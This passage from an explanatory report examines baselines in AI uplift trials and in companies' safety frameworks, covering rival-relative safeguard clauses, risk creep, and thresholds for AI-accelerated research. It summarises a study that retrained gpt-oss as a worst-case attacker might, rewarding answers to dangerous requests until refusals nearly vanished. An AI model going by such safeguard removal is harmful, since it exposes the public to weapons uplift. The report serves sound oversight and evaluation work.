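| Zhang and colleagues | A search setting that leaves out AI answers, and a log of AI use on the study's platform | The log did not cover other devices or websites |
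| Hong and colleagues | Firewalls on the study's laptops and network, which also blocked AI answers in search results | Participants went home after each session |

Hong and colleagues took the most care to prevent contamination. They also blocked email and messaging, and let the control arm read online forums but not post questions there. They told participants not to study the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional help from AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had got the full benefit of AI, c would be about 0.05, and a true difference of 20 points would have shrunk only to 19. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Contamination could explain the result only if many more people in the control arm used AI without reporting it.

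Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' honesty. They point out that most participants doing written tasks were hourly staff who worked on site and earned no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat. If some did cheat, the true uplift was probably larger than the trial found. A few participants also found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of them.

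Whether AI in the control arm is a flaw depends on what the trial is for. Measuring how much AI of any kind adds to a person's abilities requires a pre-AI baseline. In the example, that effect is 20 points, so a trial that reports 12 is wrong. But if 40% of people would use AI search answers anyway, 12 points may be a fair estimate of what another equally good AI system adds to the internet as people now use it, which is measured against a post-AI baseline. Some companies' policies fix the comparison to the tools of 2021 or 2023. A trial can only approximate those conditions, because a firewall can block chatbots but can't remove web pages that people have since written with AI or undo what participants have learned from using AI.

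Recruiting for the control arm may also become harder. METR, which runs experiments on whether AI speeds up software developers, reported in 2026 that it was struggling to find developers willing to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones who think AI helps them most. If so, those who take part gain less from AI than other developers, and the experiment underestimates the average benefit even if nobody in the control arm cheats.

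## Baselines written into AI companies' safety policies

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. Under most of these frameworks, a model counts as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do, and the companies differ in what they assume people can already do.

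Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI companies' safety policies and finds that developers do not consistently state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline is fixed at a date such as 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the models already available.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose a small team has a 1% chance of completing an attack without AI, a 3% chance with the best model already on the market and a 3.3% chance with a new model. The new model more than triples the chance against a pre-AI baseline, but raises it by only a tenth against a post-AI one.

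### The wording in each framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest pre-AI baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the novices in this comparison have search engines and textbooks but no modern chatbot. A model that reaches the threshold needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI also uses 2021 to decide which dangers to track. One of its five tests is whether people could already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021").

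This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the 2021 baseline for biology, and OpenAI says there that it will continue to use the older framework too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) includes a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

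That world differs from OpenAI's 2021 baseline because it includes GPT-4. The gap may be small for biology, since OpenAI's 2024 trial found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4. It would be much larger for a task such as programming, where GPT-4 was already useful.

Anthropic gives no baseline date for its other biological threshold, which a model meets if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make known weapons. The wording doesn't specify whether these people already have another company's chatbot. If they do, a model could cross the threshold for new weapons, which is measured against 2023, without appearing to help significantly with known ones.

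Meta has used a post-AI baseline. According to Williams and colleagues, its February 2025 framework is based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, and a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model". This is a but-for test, which has a known weakness when either of two causes would be sufficient. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, the threat would occur without either one, so neither model is critical. If one company releases its model a week earlier, that model can be critical even though the identical later one is not.

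Three more companies compare their models with what others have released. Microsoft considers how much more a model would help an attacker than other tools would, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

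| Company and date of text | What the company compares its model with | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, biology | Tools available in 2021 | Pre-AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026, new weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Pre-AI, by Alaga and Chen's definition |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Not stated | Unclear |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Post-AI |
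| Microsoft, February 2025 | Other tools, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Probably post-AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, security | Public models with weaker security | Post-AI |

### Weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

A company can use a post-AI baseline to decide both how dangerous its model is and how much protection the model needs. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and the four companies just mentioned) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

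OpenAI has the most explicit clause, in a section called "marginal risk". If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. The reduction must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. The stated reason is that the other model would already limit how far OpenAI could reduce the risk.

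Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add only a little risk. It also promised to press the US government to regulate.

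In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions matched each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. The new version has two lists. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, including keeping its existing protections against known biological weapons. The second contains measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

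Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one company paused to build better safeguards while others kept developing AI without them, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

The change was controversial. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the release, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

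### Objections and replies

Williams and colleagues accept that comparing safeguards with a rival's is intuitively reasonable, since a company may see little reason to spend time and money on protections that don't make the world appreciably safer. But they doubt that a company can tell when its protections make so little difference, because it would have to establish three things about models it did not build.

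The company would need to know that the rival's model is as capable as it seems. Capability is hard to judge even in a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors' announcements are a worse guide, since the companies making them may exaggerate or use tests that are not comparable.

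The company would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. This is hard to judge because some safeguards are secret, others operate before release and leave no visible trace, and different methods can protect equally well. Errors here are dangerous because companies react to each other. Suppose two companies both follow OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the other, and their safeguards score 10 and 9 on some scale. If each could measure the other's score exactly, the rule would not let either drop below 9. But suppose each underestimates the other by 20%. The first company estimates the second's score at 7.2 and lowers its own to 7.5. The second then estimates the first's score at 6.0 and lowers its own to 6.5. Both believe they have kept the rule, but both are now less safe than either was at the start.

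Finally, the company would need to know that weaker safeguards leave total risk about the same. Whether they do depends on the kind of harm. A determined attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest protection, so a second unprotected model may add little risk. But accidental harms, such as the bad health advice and harm to users' mental health that Williams and colleagues mention, probably grow with the number of people who use a risky model.

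In an invented example, two companies have 100 million users each. The first company's model seriously harms 2 users per million, and the second's, which has better safeguards, seriously harms 0.5 per million. Together the models seriously harm 250 people. If the second company drops to the first one's standard, the total rises to 400, an increase of 60%, even though its model is then no worse than one already on the market.

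Williams and colleagues note that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths and do more damage than with either alone, so a second model can add risk even for deliberate attacks.

They also find the practice odd compared with other industries. The European transport principle of "at least as good" also compares a new system with existing ones, but an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. The closest precedent they found is virus research, where one more laboratory studying the same virus as others may add relatively little risk. Unlike AI companies, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

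The argument for relaxing safeguards is probably strongest for those against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing a company's model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison with open models when deciding how well to guard their own. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for other safeguards.

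OpenAI's conditions address some of these objections. Because OpenAI must stay ahead of the other developer on safety, a single reckless company can't lower OpenAI's standards all the way to its own, and a public announcement gives outsiders a chance to object. Neither condition helps much if OpenAI misjudges the rival. Anthropic's collective action argument concerns a different question, whether one company's restraint would achieve anything. Its strength depends on how much a careful company at the frontier improves what the others do.

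Anthropic also uses competitors as a baseline for raising its standards. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

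The first two promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, the policy relies on disclosure and on who makes the decision.

### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. One careless release could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or each company could accept a small increase in risk that nobody notices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual version "risk creep".

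If each new model is 20% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the risk after n releases is 1.2ⁿ times what it was at the start.

| Release | Compared with the riskiest earlier model | Compared with the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 times | 1.20 times |
| 2nd | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| 3rd | 1.2 times | 1.73 times |
| 4th | 1.2 times | 2.07 times |
| 10th | 1.2 times | 6.19 times |

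A company that allows any increase of up to 25% over existing models would approve all ten releases. A company with a fixed baseline and a limit of double the starting risk would reject the fourth. Smaller increases would also exceed that limit eventually, at the fifteenth release if each one raises risk by 5%.

Testing is unlikely to catch any one such step. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to detect even a doubling reliably, so it would probably have missed a 20% increase. Companies released four leading models while the trial was under way. If each had raised the risk by 20%, together they would have doubled it before anyone saw the results for the older models.

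The fixed baseline also has a weakness. Once the fourth model is available, a fifth company's model that only matches it also breaks the limit, even though an attacker gains almost nothing from having a second one. The fixed limit correctly shows that the world has become twice as dangerous, but not which company could make it safer by holding back. It also puts the whole burden on whichever company releases fourth, although that company added no more in percentage terms than each of the three before it.

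A sixfold increase over a fixed baseline, like any ratio, doesn't show whether the risk was large or small to begin with, so judging it still takes an estimate of absolute risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must estimate the absolute risk left after safeguards for each threat it covers. The company also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised much of the August 2026 report but liked that it covered both absolute and added risk.

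If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both explicitly approve it. This makes it harder for managers under commercial pressure to excuse a release by citing a rival. But the policy does not define "a major role", and increases in risk can still add up even if more people must approve them. A board that looked only at the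 latest 20% increase could approve ten in a row. The estimates of absolute risk protect better against this accumulation, if they are accurate enough to show it.

### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by training it further, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

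Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the model as a well-equipped attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, including finding errors deliberately put into laboratory protocols. They trained a separate version on hacking challenges.

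They compared the biology version with several other models and with people.

| Compared with | Result for the retrained gpt-oss | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, without refusals | Lower on three of four in-house tests and one point higher on the fourth, but about level on outside tests | To judge whether it fell short of the High threshold |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Level or slightly ahead on most in-house tests, clearly ahead on one | To judge how much the release would add to what people could already download |
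| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind at finding errors in protocols | To judge whether it had reached expert ability |

The comparison with o3 indirectly uses the 2021 baseline. OpenAI had already judged that o3 gave novices too little help, relative to 2021 tools, to count as High, so a weaker model should also fall short. OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology, so a score below ChatGPT Agent's would not have shown whether gpt-oss was below the threshold.

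This reasoning assumes that the judgement about o3 is right and that test scores indicate how much a model would help a novice, which nobody measured in this study. It is also weaker for the outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, because the retrained model scored about as well as o3 on them. If o3 falls below the threshold, a model that matches it probably does too, but without any margin.

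The comparison with other open models uses a post-AI baseline. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On the outside tests, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It also scored significantly higher than all the other open models in the comparison on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

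The comparison was not quite equal, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models. An attacker could retrain those models too, so the table probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. In a fairer comparison, which used the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

The retrained model also did worse at hacking than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues did not present them as a final judgement of its risk.

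Scoring below o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss is not dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards, whereas scoring close to other open models supports the claim that withholding it would achieve little, which could be true even of a very dangerous model. OpenAI gave the second comparison more weight than it had in earlier releases because it could not fix an open model after release. That permanence is also a reason for caution about using the comparison repeatedly, since gpt-oss, once public, became part of the baseline for every later open model, including on the tests where it had scored slightly higher than existing open models.

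### Measuring progress without AI

Companies also worry that AI will speed up AI research, so that new dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare. OpenAI again uses a past date as its baseline. Its Critical threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

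Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. The second condition requires an estimate of how fast AI would progress without that help.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that capability normally grows each year as if developers had 9 times as much computing power, because they have 3 times as much hardware and their methods are 3 times as efficient. Doubling that rate would give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. In general, speeding up progress by a factor of *a* gives 9ᵃ-fold growth in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, because research may have diminishing returns.

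The rate of progress must be double two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The next table shows why the second baseline matters, with 1 as the normal rate of progress.

| Invented case | Actual rate | Expected without AI | Fastest past rate without AI | Threshold met? |
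|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Other sources of progress dry up, and AI makes up for them | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| More staff and computers provide most of the speed-up | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | Probably not |

Anthropic revised the wording in July 2026 to deal with the second case, in which AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that this trend might continue, while the threshold should capture the start of a process in which progress keeps getting faster. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

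The result in the third case depends on what the rate expected without AI includes. If it includes the new staff and computers, the actual rate is only 1.25 times as high, which is short of doubling. If it is a projection of the old trend, the rate has doubled. Anthropic requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the result then depends on whether AI's contribution of 0.4 to an increase of 1 is "substantial".

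The choice of baseline can determine whether Anthropic is judged to have reached the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Suppose that AI caused 60% of an exact doubling. Progress without AI would then have been 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied that rate by only 1.43 (2 ÷ 1.4). Anthropic would have reached the threshold when compared with the old trend, but would be well short of it when compared with a world that has the same staff and computers but no help from AI.

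The old trend is also uncertain, because AI did not start helping on a particular day. Zinner (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident its 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI. If so, the baseline should include the faster pace of 2025. With invented rates of 1 in 2024, 1.3 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026, the acceleration is a factor of 2.4 measured from 2024 but 1.85 measured from 2025.

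### Anthropic's determination in November 2026

Anthropic's published statements changed quickly. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth in a year, and a factor of 2 means 81-fold. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the absolute risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

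On September 1, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". This compares the model with a moving baseline, so if AI is already making each year's progress faster than the last, a model can match the trend and still bring the company closer to the threshold.

Anthropic next discussed the matter in its prospectus, filed with US securities regulators. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by how fast it was progressing overall and by the models it expected to build, not by anything it had observed in current ones. It also removed a sentence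 saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day before that filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. In a summary written for the card, METR (2026) also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

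The system card and the filing are consistent, because the card concerns one existing model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy sensibly allows a determination based on expectation. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would learn about the acceleration too late to prepare for it.

However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

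It is also unclear which of the policy's duties now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Its promise to delay development when all its competitors have strong safeguards applies only if it has such a model, and its promise to delay when it is well ahead applies only if it has one or is about to develop one. The determination rests on models that Anthropic expects to build, but in the filing it did not say which models, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.
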